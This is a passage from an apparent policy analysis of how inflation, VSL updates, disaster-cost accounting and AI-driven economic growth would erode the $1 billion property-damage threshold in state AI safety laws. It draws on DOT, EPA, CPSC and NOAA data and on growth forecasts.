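| 2014 | $9.4 million | 2.13 | 106 |
| 2015 | $9.6 million | 2.08 | 104 |
| 2016 | $9.9 million | 2.02 | 101 |
| 2017 | $10.2 million | 1.96 | 98 |
| 2018 | $10.5 million | 1.90 | 95 |
| 2019 | $10.9 million | 1.83 | 92 |
| 2020 | $11.6 million | 1.72 | 86 |
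| 2021 | $11.8 million | 1.69 | 85 |
| 2022 | $12.5 million | 1.60 | 80 |
| 2023 | $13.2 million | 1.52 | 76 |
| 2024 | $13.7 million | 1.46 | 73 |
| 2025 | $14.2 million | 1.41 | 70 |

The VSL rose by 56 percent in thirteen years, or about 3.5 percent a year. A rate of $20 million written into law in 2012 would have been more than twice the department's VSL at the time, but would be only about 1.4 times the VSL now. This comparison concerns only how the two amounts change relative to each other, since the VSL is meant for small risks and is not the correct price of a catastrophe.

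If the VSL keeps growing at 3.5 percent a year, it will reach $20 million in about ten years:

$14.2 million × 1.035^10 = $20.0 million

The VSL would therefore pass $20 million in about 2035. The department would announce the 2035 value in early 2036 if it kept to its present timetable. The date depends on which past period is used for the projection. From 2012 to 2019 the VSL grew by 2.6 percent a year, and at that pace it would pass $20 million in 2039. Since 2019 it has grown by 4.5 percent a year, which would move the date to 2033.

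Once the department values preventing 50 deaths at more than $1 billion, $1 billion of property damage would still count as a catastrophe, just as 50 casualties would. To keep the threshold at 1.4 times the value of preventing 50 deaths, as it is today, legislators would have to raise it to about $1.41 billion by 2035.

The $10 million rate in the earlier versions of the California and New York bills was below the VSL, which had passed $10 million in 2017, eight years before those bills. By 2025, the rate was about 70 percent of the VSL. Halving the casualty threshold raised the rate above the VSL.

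Both rates look less unusual given the department's own uncertainty about the VSL. Its analysts must test their results with a low and a high value, which were $5.2 million and $12.9 million in 2012. If those limits had grown in step with the VSL, they would now be about $8.1 million and $20.1 million. The old rate of $10 million falls inside that range, and the present rate of $20 million is just below its upper limit. The date when the VSL reaches $20 million is therefore far less certain than the choice of growth rate suggests, because a VSL at the upper limit would already have reached it. This uncertainty affects the ratio's decline much less, since the decline depends on how fast the VSL grows.

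The ratio of 1.4 also applies only to an incident in which all 50 casualties die. The state laws count serious injuries as well, and the department values an injury as a fraction of the VSL: 0.105 for an injury classed as serious on a medical scale, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one. At the 2025 VSL, preventing 50 deaths is worth $710 million, while preventing 50 serious injuries is worth about $75 million. A $1 billion loss is therefore 1.4 to 13 times the value of preventing 50 casualties, depending on how many would be deaths and how severe the injuries would be, although "serious injury" in a statute may not match the medical category.

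### Who decides whether the number moves

The department updates the VSL every year under its own guidance. Trottenberg and Rivkin cite three executive orders, an internal departmental order and Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions on cost-benefit analysis, as authority for valuing safety in money. But the VSL, the formula and the plan for yearly updates come from memos that officials address to colleagues. Putnam and Coes (2021) sent out the 2021 version, *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, while both were in acting posts, and their successors could replace it with another memo.

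The department's VSL fell out of date in its early years despite adjustments for inflation. The department set it at $2.5 million in 1993, provided for inflation adjustments in the same memo, and had raised it to $3.0 million by January 2002. Gribbin (2008), in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, called that value "seriously out of date" and replaced it with $5.8 million. Inflation since 2002 accounts for only a small part of the difference. Newer studies had produced higher estimates, and the department also found that it had adjusted the figure incorrectly, using a price index for the whole economy instead of the CPI and ignoring the growth of real incomes.

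The department has not always updated the value every year either. Trottenberg and Rivkin (2011) acknowledge in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* that the department published no revision in 2010, but add that the value would have stayed at $6.0 million anyway. The department seems to have skipped 2012 as well, because its February 2013 memo gives July 2011 as the date of the latest update. The 2013 memo nonetheless describes the updates since 2008 as annual.

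These gaps did no lasting damage, because the formula goes back to a base year. The 2011 update compared prices and labor costs in 2010 with those in 2007, and so covered three years at once:

$5.8008 million × (218.056 / 207.342) × (101.275 / 99.775)^0.55 = $6.15 million

The department rounded this to $6.2 million. SB 1047, by contrast, would have applied each year's inflation to the threshold then in force. If officials had missed a year, every later threshold could have been too low.

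Revisions of the method have changed the VSL far more than any yearly update. The old method gave $6.2 million for 2010. When the department recalculated the 2010 figure with the new studies and the new elasticity, it got $8.86 million, 43 percent more. At 3.5 percent a year, the formula would take about ten years to raise the figure that much.

The yearly update now depends less on officials remembering to issue a memo. The Department of Transportation tells analysts to apply the formula themselves with published price and earnings data, and says it will rewrite the guidance only when it makes larger changes to the method. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the part of the department that regulates trucks and buses, uses the new value in its yearly estimates of what crashes cost, as its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) explains.

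### Other agencies' values

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) maintains a separate VSL, based on its own review of the research, and also updates it each year for inflation and real income. HHS's *Standard RIA Values 2026* (2026) puts the figure for 2025 about 55 percent above its 2013 level in nominal terms, while the transportation VSL rose 54 percent over the same years. For 2024, HHS's *Standard RIA Values 2025* (2025) reported a 49 percent increase since 2013, the same as the increase in the transportation figure. A legislature that cared only about the rate of growth could therefore choose either series and get almost the same result.

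The level of the VSL can change easily. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates goods such as toys and furniture, issued guidance that set the VSL of a child at $26 million, twice that of an adult, for use in testing how much an analysis depends on its assumptions. The commissioners had approved the guidance by three votes to two (CPSC, 2024). At $26 million each, preventing the deaths of 50 children would have been worth $1.3 billion, more than the states' property threshold.

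The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the higher value rested on four surveys, some conducted outside the United States and none about accidents involving products. The value would also have halved on a child's eighteenth birthday. Other agencies use a single value for all ages, and the commission feared that courts would strike down rules that relied on a novel multiplier. It added that doubling the VSL could look like an attempt to inflate the benefits of regulation. It has returned to a single VSL, which it adjusts for inflation and other economic factors.

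The scientific objections raised in 2026 date from at least 2023, when Viscusi and Lisa Robinson, two of the five economists who had advised the transportation department, criticized the commission's proposal. Robinson had co-written the research behind the proposal but thought the evidence on the size of the difference was too uncertain. That evidence was just as uncertain when the commissioners adopted the guidance in 2024. The notice also relies on a 2025 executive order that brought independent agencies under White House guidance, so both the legal setting and the commissioners' judgment had changed.

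### The EPA stops valuing some deaths avoided

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in January 2026, when it announced in its economic analysis of new limits for gas turbines that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in its modeling (EPA, 2026). It had long adjusted its VSL for inflation and income growth, and multiplied it by the number of early deaths it expected an air pollution rule to prevent. In 2011, when the transportation department still used an elasticity of 0.55, Trottenberg and Rivkin described the EPA's elasticity as slightly different.

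The decision covers two pollutants, fine particles and ozone. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics research institute Resources for the Future, attributes most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades to fewer deaths from these pollutants. In 2024, for example, the EPA estimated that a tighter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032.

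The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision". It objected especially to using one national average for the benefit of each ton of pollution avoided, because a ton's effect depends on the weather, local chemistry and how many people live nearby. Its list of uncertainties also includes the valuation of deaths and the adjustment for income growth, the two parts of the VSL that the transportation department updates by formula.

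Resources for the Future replies that the EPA already published confidence intervals and tested its results under different assumptions, and that several scientific panels had reviewed its methods. It also points out that costs are uncertain too. The EPA still gives a dollar total for costs in its turbine analysis, where it expects the rule to save industry between $33.8 million and $87.0 million over eight years at a 3 percent discount rate, but it reports the change in pollution only in tons.

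The EPA is right that a single figure can hide a great deal of uncertainty. The Department of Transportation handles the same problem by requiring a low and a high value, which lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the VSL. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish such a range, but a much weaker reason to leave out the value of deaths avoided, because readers who see a dollar figure for costs and none for lives can easily treat the missing figure as zero.

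EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin responded to the criticism by writing that the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets pollution limits, ABC News (2026) reported. It will be harder to check whether the agency does so. Joe Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, said in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* (2026) that the change denies the public key knowledge about the effects of reducing pollution.

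The EPA did not lower its VSL or abandon the formula for updating it, so the announcement would not have immediately changed a state AI threshold tied to that VSL. But the EPA has less reason to keep the VSL current if the agency no longer uses it for its largest category of benefits. A threshold tied to it could then stop being updated without any decision about AI law.

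## The US list of billion-dollar disasters: adjusting for inflation but not for growth

The US government used $1 billion to identify major disasters long before legislators put the figure in AI laws. In the late 1990s the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency that forecasts the weather, began publishing a list of storms, floods, droughts and other weather disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. The list has no legal force, but NOAA's estimates have informed debates over disaster aid and federal regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The list goes back to 1980, so it shows how more than four decades of inflation and growth affect a $1 billion threshold.

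### How a disaster gets onto the list

NOAA's *Calculating the Cost of Weather and Climate Disasters* explains that analysts first estimate a disaster's cost by combining insurance and government data, and scaling up the insured losses to account for property with little or no insurance. The total covers buildings and their contents, vehicles, roads, power lines, crops, business interruption and the cost of fighting wildfires. It excludes medical costs, environmental damage and the value of a statistical life for people who died. The state AI laws also exclude deaths from their dollar threshold, although they might not count business interruption.

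The analysts then use the CPI to restate the loss in today's money, and list the disaster if the result is at least $1 billion. Since prices keep rising, an old disaster can qualify years after it happened. Climate Central, the nonprofit research group that now keeps the list, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that such disasters "inflate" their way past the threshold. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and persistent critic of the list, calculated in *Billion Dollar Disasters on Steroids* (2024) that a disaster from 1980 needed to have cost only about $260 million at the time to qualify by 2024.

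NOAA originally did not adjust for inflation. It counted a disaster only if it had cost $1 billion in the dollars of its own year. The state AI laws work the same way. Pielke (2012), in *Bad Economics at NOAA*, objected that $1 billion then bought what $400 million had bought in 1980, so inflation alone was adding disasters to recent years. NOAA began adjusting with the CPI that year and added 19 older disasters to the list, according to Power Magazine's *Another Billionz Update*, a reprint of a post by Pielke.

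Unlike an indexed law, which raises the threshold for new events, the list keeps its threshold at $1 billion and raises the losses from old events. Within a single edition, this makes no difference, because every disaster has to meet the same real threshold. But the real threshold falls from one edition to the next. If a law had set a $1 billion threshold in 1980 and indexed it, the threshold would have been about $3.8 billion in 2024. Seeing what indexing does therefore requires comparing different years within one edition.

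### More disasters at the same real threshold

The table uses the yearly figures in Climate Central's *Time Series*. Severe storms here means thunderstorms that bring tornadoes, hail or high wind.

| Period | Disasters | Disasters per year | Severe storms per year | Damage per year, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 33 | 3.3 | 0.8 | $23 billion |
| 1990s | 57 | 5.7 | 1.6 | $35 billion |
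| 2000s | 67 | 6.7 | 3.0 | $66 billion |
| 2010s | 131 | 13.1 | 7.8 | $105 billion |
| 2020–2025 | 138 | 23.0 | 15.3 | $151 billion |

The number of disasters per year rose sevenfold even though the threshold's buying power stayed the same. Severe storms account for about three quarters of the increase. They are also the cheapest kind of disaster on the list, averaging $2.3 billion in NOAA's figures through 2021, against $20.3 billion for tropical cyclones. Many severe storms cause damage close to the threshold, so a moderate rise in the value of the houses and cars they hit can push many more over it. A major hurricane easily passes $1 billion, so growth raises its cost without adding to the count.

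NOAA stopped updating the list in 2025. According to its announcement, Climate Central took over the list that July and relaunched it on October 22 with the same method and lead scientist, Adam Smith, who had run the project at NOAA for 15 years. By September 2026 the list had 453 disasters, which had cost more than $3.2 trillion and killed about 17,200 people, according to Climate Central's *Billion-Dollar U.S. Wildfires*.

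The yearly table adds up to only 447 disasters, including 21 for the first nine months of 2026. It treats all of a year's wildfires as one disaster, whereas since November 2026 Climate Central has also counted each billion-dollar fire separately. Counting them separately raised the 2020 total from 22 to 27, because six fires that year each cost more than $1 billion. It lowered the 2024 total from 27 to 26, presumably because no single fire that year cost enough to count. California's AI law requires the damage to come from a single incident, so regulators will also have to decide where one event ends and the next begins.

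The list also shows roughly how differently a dollar threshold and a casualty threshold can work. Climate Central's *Mid-2026 Update* (2026) reports that the 12 disasters in the first half of 2026 killed at least 183 people, 171 of them in one winter storm. If the state AI laws covered weather, nearly all of these disasters would have qualified through property damage, but only the winter storm would have passed 50 casualties on deaths alone. A few others might have passed once serious injuries were counted. The comparison is one-sided, because the list omits events such as deadly heat waves that did less than $1 billion of damage.

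### Pielke's objection: there is more to destroy

Pielke's objection in 2012 was about growth as well as inflation. Between 1980 and 2011, Americans built more houses and filled them with more expensive things. Adjusting for both inflation and this growth, Pielke estimated that $1 billion of damage in 2011 was equivalent to about $170 million in 1980. Adjusting for inflation alone gives $400 million.

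Suppose a storm did $200 million of damage in 1980. That is $500 million in 2011 prices, so the storm stays off a list that adjusts only for the CPI. The same storm in 2011 would have destroyed about $1.18 billion of property and qualified. The list would show one more disaster in 2011 than in 1980, although the weather was the same.

Pielke's two figures imply that the property at risk grew by a factor of 2.35 in real terms over those 31 years, or about 2.8 percent a year. Disaster researchers call the people and property at risk "exposure". In *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”* (*npj Natural Hazards*, 2024), Pielke argued that adjusting for inflation but not for exposure biases the list toward recent years.

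### Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and today

The usual correction, normalization, estimates what a past disaster would cost if it struck today. In its common form, it multiplies the original loss by three ratios:

normalized loss = loss at the time × change in prices × change in real wealth per person × change in population

For a hurricane, researchers use the population of the counties it hit, because the coast may have grown much faster than the country.

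Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida in 1992. NOAA's list, which adjusts only for the CPI, put its cost at $58.9 billion in 2023 dollars. Pielke gives a normalized figure of $119.9 billion, based on *Normalized hurricane damage in the continental United States 1900–2017* (Weinkle, Landsea and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote. The reinsurance company Swiss Re separately estimated in 2022 that a repeat of Andrew would cost $120 billion.

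On these figures, growth in population and wealth slightly more than doubled the damage, beyond anything inflation did:

$119.9 billion / $58.9 billion = 2.04

A smaller storm that did $491 million of damage in 1992, measured in 2023 prices, would therefore do $1 billion if it struck in 2023. It would fall short of a CPI-indexed $1 billion threshold in 1992 but meet it in 2023.

The factor of two is uncertain because estimates of Andrew's original cost differ. NOAA's National Hurricane Center put it at $31.5 billion in 1992 dollars, or $68.7 billion in 2023 dollars. If that is right, growth in exposure added about 75 percent rather than 104 percent. Over 31 years, that is about 1.8 percent a year rather than 2.3 percent.

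Over longer periods, the two methods can give very different estimates of the same storm's damage. The Great Miami Hurricane of 1926 did about $105 million of damage at the time. Consumer prices rose roughly fourteenfold by 2018, which makes the loss about $1.5 billion, not far above the threshold. Yet Weinkle and colleagues' normalized total for hurricanes in 1926 is $244 billion, the highest of any year in their record, and most of it comes from that one storm. The normalized figure is so much higher because it also accounts for growth since 1926, when Miami was a small city.

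Normalization assumes that a storm would destroy the same share of buildings today as it did when it first hit. But stronger building codes may have made newer houses harder to destroy, in which case the calculation overstates what a repeat of the storm would cost.

### What NOAA and other researchers replied

NOAA accepted that growth raises the count. On the final version of the list's web page, it calls the increase in population and material wealth "an important cause for the rising costs". It also blames weak building codes, development in vulnerable places and changes in some kinds of extreme weather. In a 2013 paper that Pielke quotes, Smith and Richard Katz had written that the rising trends were "greatly diminished" once the data allowed for exposure.

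In *NOAA responds to peer reviewed critique*, the journalist Andrew Revkin asked Smith about Pielke's 2024 paper. Smith answered that NOAA was working to include data on changes in exposure and vulnerability. Smith also said the paper contained several misunderstandings and that NOAA was considering a reply in the same journal.

Much of the remaining dispute is about climate change. Pielke objected that officials, including President Biden, had cited the list as evidence that climate change was making disasters worse. NOAA says on its web page that the list "has no focus on climate event attribution", meaning it doesn't try to measure how much climate change contributed to the disasters.

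Researchers also disagree about how much of the increase remains after normalization. Pielke's paper cites several studies in which US losses from hurricanes, floods and tornadoes fell relative to GDP. *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900−2018* (Grinsted et al., 2019) adjusts for wealth differently, by converting each storm's damage into the area of land it would have had to destroy completely. It finds that the most damaging hurricanes have become much more frequent, mainly because of global warming.

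Pielke reported that the average loss per disaster on the list had fallen by about 80 percent since 1980 as a share of GDP. *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* (Fix, 2025) attacks this claim. The figure is easy to misread because an average falls when many small disasters join the list, even if total damage is rising. In Climate Central's figures, total damage per year rose about 6.5 times in real terms from the 1980s to 2020–2025, while real GDP less than tripled. Part of that rise comes from the threshold, because a disaster's losses enter the total only once they reach $1 billion. Pielke also cites a broader database, which includes smaller events and shows no increase in losses as a share of GDP between 1990 and 2019. It is therefore unclear whether a threshold tied to GDP would have kept the number of disasters steady.

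### The effect on an indexed legal threshold

For a legal threshold, it doesn't matter whether a storm's damage passed $1 billion because of the climate or because there were more houses in its path. The same would be true of a cyberattack that destroyed equipment across a region, since the damage would depend partly on how much equipment the region has.

Indexing a threshold to the CPI delays the change in the law's reach but doesn't prevent it. Suppose an attack would destroy $700 million of property today, and the property exposed to it grows by 2.3 percent a year in real terms, the higher of the two rates from Hurricane Andrew. With 3 percent inflation, the damage would pass a fixed $1 billion threshold in the seventh year. If the law indexed the threshold, the damage would pass it in the sixteenth year. At Pielke's national rate of 2.8 percent a year, passing the indexed threshold would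 take 13 years, and faster growth from AI would shorten the period further.

Hurricanes are only a rough guide to the rate, because coastal houses may multiply faster or slower than the servers, transformers and bank balances that an AI-assisted attack might reach. Better defenses could also offset the growth, as stronger roofs do for hurricane damage. A company with spare equipment and good backups may lose less in an attack even as its assets grow.

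The way officials estimate damage can matter more than either inflation or growth. NOAA put the cost of Hurricane Idalia, which hit Florida in 2023, at about $3.5 billion. Pielke pointed out that insured losses were only about $310 million. Doubling them, as the National Hurricane Center used to do to estimate total damage, gives less than $700 million, which would keep Idalia off the billion-dollar list. Doubling is a crude rule, and NOAA may have had good reasons for its higher figure, but it told Pielke that it could not share much of the underlying data because private companies owned it. NOAA's figure is more than five times the doubled one, and at 3 percent inflation, prices would take more than 50 years to rise that much. None of the three state laws specifies how to estimate damage, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether an incident qualifies even if the threshold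 kept up with prices.

Drift from growth is also easier to defend than drift from inflation. An event that crosses a fixed threshold because of inflation does no more real damage than it would have done before, whereas one that crosses an indexed threshold because of growth has destroyed $1 billion of property at constant prices. A legislature may want the law to cover that loss even if the country has become rich enough to absorb it more easily. But if it wants the law to single out attacks of a given destructive power, adjusting the threshold by the CPI alone will not be enough.

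## What AI-driven growth would do to a $1 billion threshold

How quickly economic growth pushes more attacks over a $1 billion threshold depends partly on how much AI adds to that growth. In the lowest forecast, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. In the highest, the economy grows by 18 percent a year and doubles in size about every four years.

### Inflation and growth in late 2026

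US consumer prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to September 2026, up from 3.4 percent in the year to August, according to CBS News' *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026). Energy caused much of the rise. *September CPI Report Shows Inflation at a 3.7% Annual Rate* (Solberg, 2026) puts the core rate, which excludes food and energy, at 2.6 percent. Prices rose another 0.4 percent in October, but there is no 12-month rate for that month because the government shutdown of autumn 2025 interrupted data collection and left the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) without an October 2025 figure for comparison, according to *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026).

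The increase reported in BLS's *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026) averages about 4.1 percent a year. A $1 billion threshold written into law in October 2021 would now be worth about $820 million in October 2021 dollars.

Real GDP also grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and nominal GDP at 6.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A full year of nominal growth at 6.2 percent would shrink a fixed threshold by 5.8 percent relative to the economy. But real growth was only 2.2 percent in the second quarter, and the agency first estimated third-quarter real growth at 3.4 percent.

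The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects federal revenue of $5.6 trillion in fiscal 2026, or 17.5 percent of GDP. That implies a GDP of about $32 trillion, so the United States produces $1 billion of goods and services roughly every 16 minutes.

### What forecasters expect AI to add

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth. According to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, he concluded that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it can affect are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. His estimates of the effect on GDP are slightly larger. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses their midpoint, a total gain of 1.25 percent over ten years, or 0.12 percent a year.

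The arithmetic behind such estimates is simple, and the disagreement is about the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can take over by the average productivity gain on those tasks and by labor's share of costs:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

This calculation gives about 20 percent more productivity over a decade, or 1.8 percent a year. The middle number, the average gain, matters most. Acemoglu used 27 percent, from early studies of call centers and writing tasks. The newer paper uses 175 percent because in its experiments the time needed for a task fell by 8 percent with each year of progress in AI models, and it projects that trend five years ahead. With 27 percent instead, the same calculation gives about 3 percent over the decade. Acemoglu's result is lower still because he expected firms to automate only some of the tasks that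 AI could do.

The 20 percent estimate assumes that gains measured in an experiment carry over to whole occupations. A consultant who finishes a report in half the time may still wait a week for the client to read it. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low because it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research.

Most other estimates lie between these two. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expected widespread adoption to raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years, about 0.7 percent a year. Karger and colleagues also describe these forecasts:

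| Forecast | AI's estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | US output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year on productivity |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year on output per worker in highly exposed countries |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel add that the gains in growth would probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas. If AI only makes existing work cheaper, growth returns to its old rate once every firm has adopted AI. The economy ends up larger, but a fixed threshold then shrinks relative to the economy no faster than it did before.

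Official forecasters are close to the cautious end. CBO expects AI to make US output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been (reported in Bove, 2026, *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). AEI, a Washington think tank, puts this effect at 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects total real growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, while the Trump administration expects 3.0 percent. CBO's figure is low in large part because it expects the population to grow by only 0.3 percent a year.

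### What economists and AI experts said in a survey

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public to predict real GDP growth. The median respondent in every group expected 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in most official and private forecasts. The respondents also described what would happen under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

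On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under that scenario was 3.5 percent, and the median for the expert groups combined was around 4 percent. The United States last grew at 3.5 percent over a full decade between 1992 and 2001.

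Economists gave various reasons for expecting so little growth in a world where machines can do most jobs. Some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected a shortage of power plants, chips and data centers, or thought that an aging population and trade wars would offset part of the gain. Several doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has.

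The survey closed in February 2026 and AI has advanced quickly since, so 14 percent may now be too low. Raising it would change the growth forecast less than one might expect. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. An economist certain of the rapid scenario might still expect growth of 3.5 percent, though the economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under that scenario ran from 1.0 to 7.0 percent.

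### Models of explosive growth

In some economic models, AI leads to much faster growth. Ordinarily, a firm that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI can do those people's work, the firm can spend its profits on more machines and AI, then use the profits from the added output to buy still more. AI that also does research makes each round of investment more productive than the last. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which the growth rate keeps rising.

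Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated about even odds of growth far above historical rates by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. They wrote that regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling such systems could hold growth back. Korinek has modeled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. *The economic alignment problem* includes a similar scenario, in which output growth rises from about 2 to 18 percent a year.

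Aggregate data so far show little sign of either mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff study completed mostly in June, found that AI's effect on national productivity had been small and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. It also found a boom in data center construction. Building data centers adds to GDP immediately, whether or not the AI they run later makes other firms more productive, so strong growth in a single quarter is weak evidence for models of explosive growth.

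### The threshold in 2035 and 2045

The projections start from 2025 and use real growth rates per person of 1, 5, 10 and 30 percent a year. They assume annual inflation of 2.5 percent, close to the current core rate, and annual population growth of 0.3 percent, as CBO projects. CBO expects inflation to return to about 2 percent in 2030, measured by a different price index from the CPI, so 2.5 percent may be slightly high for the later years.

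In all four cases, $1 billion loses the same buying power:

2035: $1 billion / 1.025^10 = $781 million in 2025 dollars
2045: $1 billion / 1.025^20 = $610 million in 2025 dollars

As inflation reduces the real value of $1 billion, the amount of damage implicitly equated with one casualty also falls, from $20 million to $15.6 million and then $12.2 million. If inflation stayed at 3.7 percent instead, $1 billion would be worth $695 million in real terms by 2035.

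The share of GDP also depends on growth per person, g, and on population. After t years, compared with 2025, it is

1 / (1.025 × (1 + g) × 1.003)^t

With 5 percent growth this is 1 / 1.0795^10 in 2035, or 46.5 percent of the starting share.

The last calculation concerns the Department of Transportation's VSL, which was $14.2 million for 2025. With an income elasticity of 1, and assuming for now that typical earnings keep pace with output per person, the number of years until it reaches $20 million is

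t = ln(20 / 14.2) / ln(1.025 × (1 + g))

Dividing the numerator, 0.3425, by the denominators 0.0346, 0.0735, 0.1200 and 0.2871 gives 9.9, 4.7, 2.9 and 1.2 years. The department publishes one value per year, so the table shows the first year whose value would exceed $20 million.

| Real growth per person | Share of GDP in 2035 (2025 = 100%) | Share of GDP in 2045 | First VSL above $20 million | Deaths equivalent to $1 billion in 2045 |
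|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 47% | 2035 | 35 |
| 5% | 47% | 22% | 2030 | 16 |
| 10% | 29% | 8.5% | 2028 | 6 |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.3% | 2027 | 0.2 |

The final column is $1 billion divided by that year's VSL. In 2025 the result was 70 deaths. The 1 percent row has the same crossing date, 2035, as a projection from the VSL's growth since 2012. With 30 percent growth, the VSL would reach $4.4 billion by 2045, so the department would value preventing one death at more than four times the property threshold.

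Most of the forecasts fall near the top of the table. CBO's projection, after subtracting population growth, is about 1.5 percent per person, which would put the VSL above $20 million in 2034. The survey median of 2.5 percent total growth would move that to 2033, and the economists' 3.5 percent, if it began right away, would move it to 2032. Acemoglu's estimate would make the baseline crossing about four months earlier. Growth in the 5 percent row is faster than the median expert expected even with rapid AI progress, and no one in these sources offers 30 percent as a central forecast.

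The fast rows also assume that the boom began in 2025, which it did not. If growth per person instead stays at 1 percent until 2030 and then accelerates, the VSL would reach $16.9 million in 2030 and first exceed $20 million in 2033 with 5 percent growth, 2032 with 10 percent, or 2031 with 30 percent. Without the acceleration, it would exceed $20 million by 2035, so even 30 percent growth would bring the date forward by only four years. The later effects are much larger, because fast growth keeps widening the gap after the VSL passes $20 million.

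Fast growth would also let much smaller attacks reach the threshold. If the value of property exposed to an attack rises in line with nominal GDP, an attack that would destroy $100 million of property today would destroy $1 billion of property 61 years from now with 1 percent growth per person, 30 years from now with 5 percent, 19 years with 10 percent and 8 years with 30 percent.

Indexing the threshold to the CPI would prevent most of its decline relative to GDP if growth is slow, but little of it if growth is fast. By 2035, an indexed threshold would keep 88 percent of its starting share of GDP with 1 percent growth, 37 percent with 10 percent growth, and 7 percent with 30 percent growth.

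The elasticity also matters more in a boom. After ten years of 10 percent growth, real income would be 2.6 times as high. With an elasticity of 1, the VSL in constant dollars would rise by the same factor. It would rise by a factor of 1.7 with the department's old elasticity of 0.55, and by 3.9 with the estimate of 1.44 that the department considered in 2013. Economists estimated these elasticities from workers whose incomes differed by far less than a few decades of explosive growth would raise incomes. The VSL of $4.4 billion is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the evidence, and nobody knows whether people that rich would pay so much for safety.

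### If the gains go to owners of capital

The VSL follows median earnings rather than GDP per person, and AI could make the two grow at different rates. If firms replace workers with software, the income that used to go to wages goes to the owners of the software, the chips and the data center land.

Suppose output per person grows by 10 percent a year, with 2.5 percent inflation as before. The threshold's share of GDP falls to 29 percent by 2035 whatever happens to wages. The VSL depends entirely on them:

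| Yearly change in real median earnings | VSL in 2035 | First VSL above $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | $47.1 million | 2028 |
| +1% | $20.1 million | 2035 |
| 0% | $18.2 million | 2039 |
| −2.5% | $14.1 million | Never |

In the last case, inflation and falling real earnings almost cancel out, so the VSL stays close to its present level indefinitely. If wages collapsed as in Korinek's model, the VSL would fall in dollar terms while the economy grew by 18 percent a year. After ten years, the threshold's share of GDP would be 15 percent of what it was originally, and a legislator making that comparison would find $1 billion far too low. A legislator who compared it with the VSL would find the threshold stricter about property damage but more lenient about deaths, because it would take more deaths to reach $1 billion.

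In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last seen in 1939. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent, and attributed about half of the decline to AI.

However, a fall in employment can raise the VSL if mainly low-paid workers lose their jobs, as probably happened in 2020. Karger and colleagues cite evidence from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent relative to other workers, while wages rose. Young workers tend to earn less than average, so losing them would raise the median. Other studies found no clear effect, and Federal Reserve staff described AI's impact on the labor market so far as small and mixed.

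We can learn little from either result about what people would pay for safety. Someone who lost a job but received a generous income from the government or from shares might pay more than before to avoid a risk of death. The department's measure leaves out such people. That matters little while most working-age adults live on wages, but it would make the VSL a poor guide if they did not.

### If AI lowers prices

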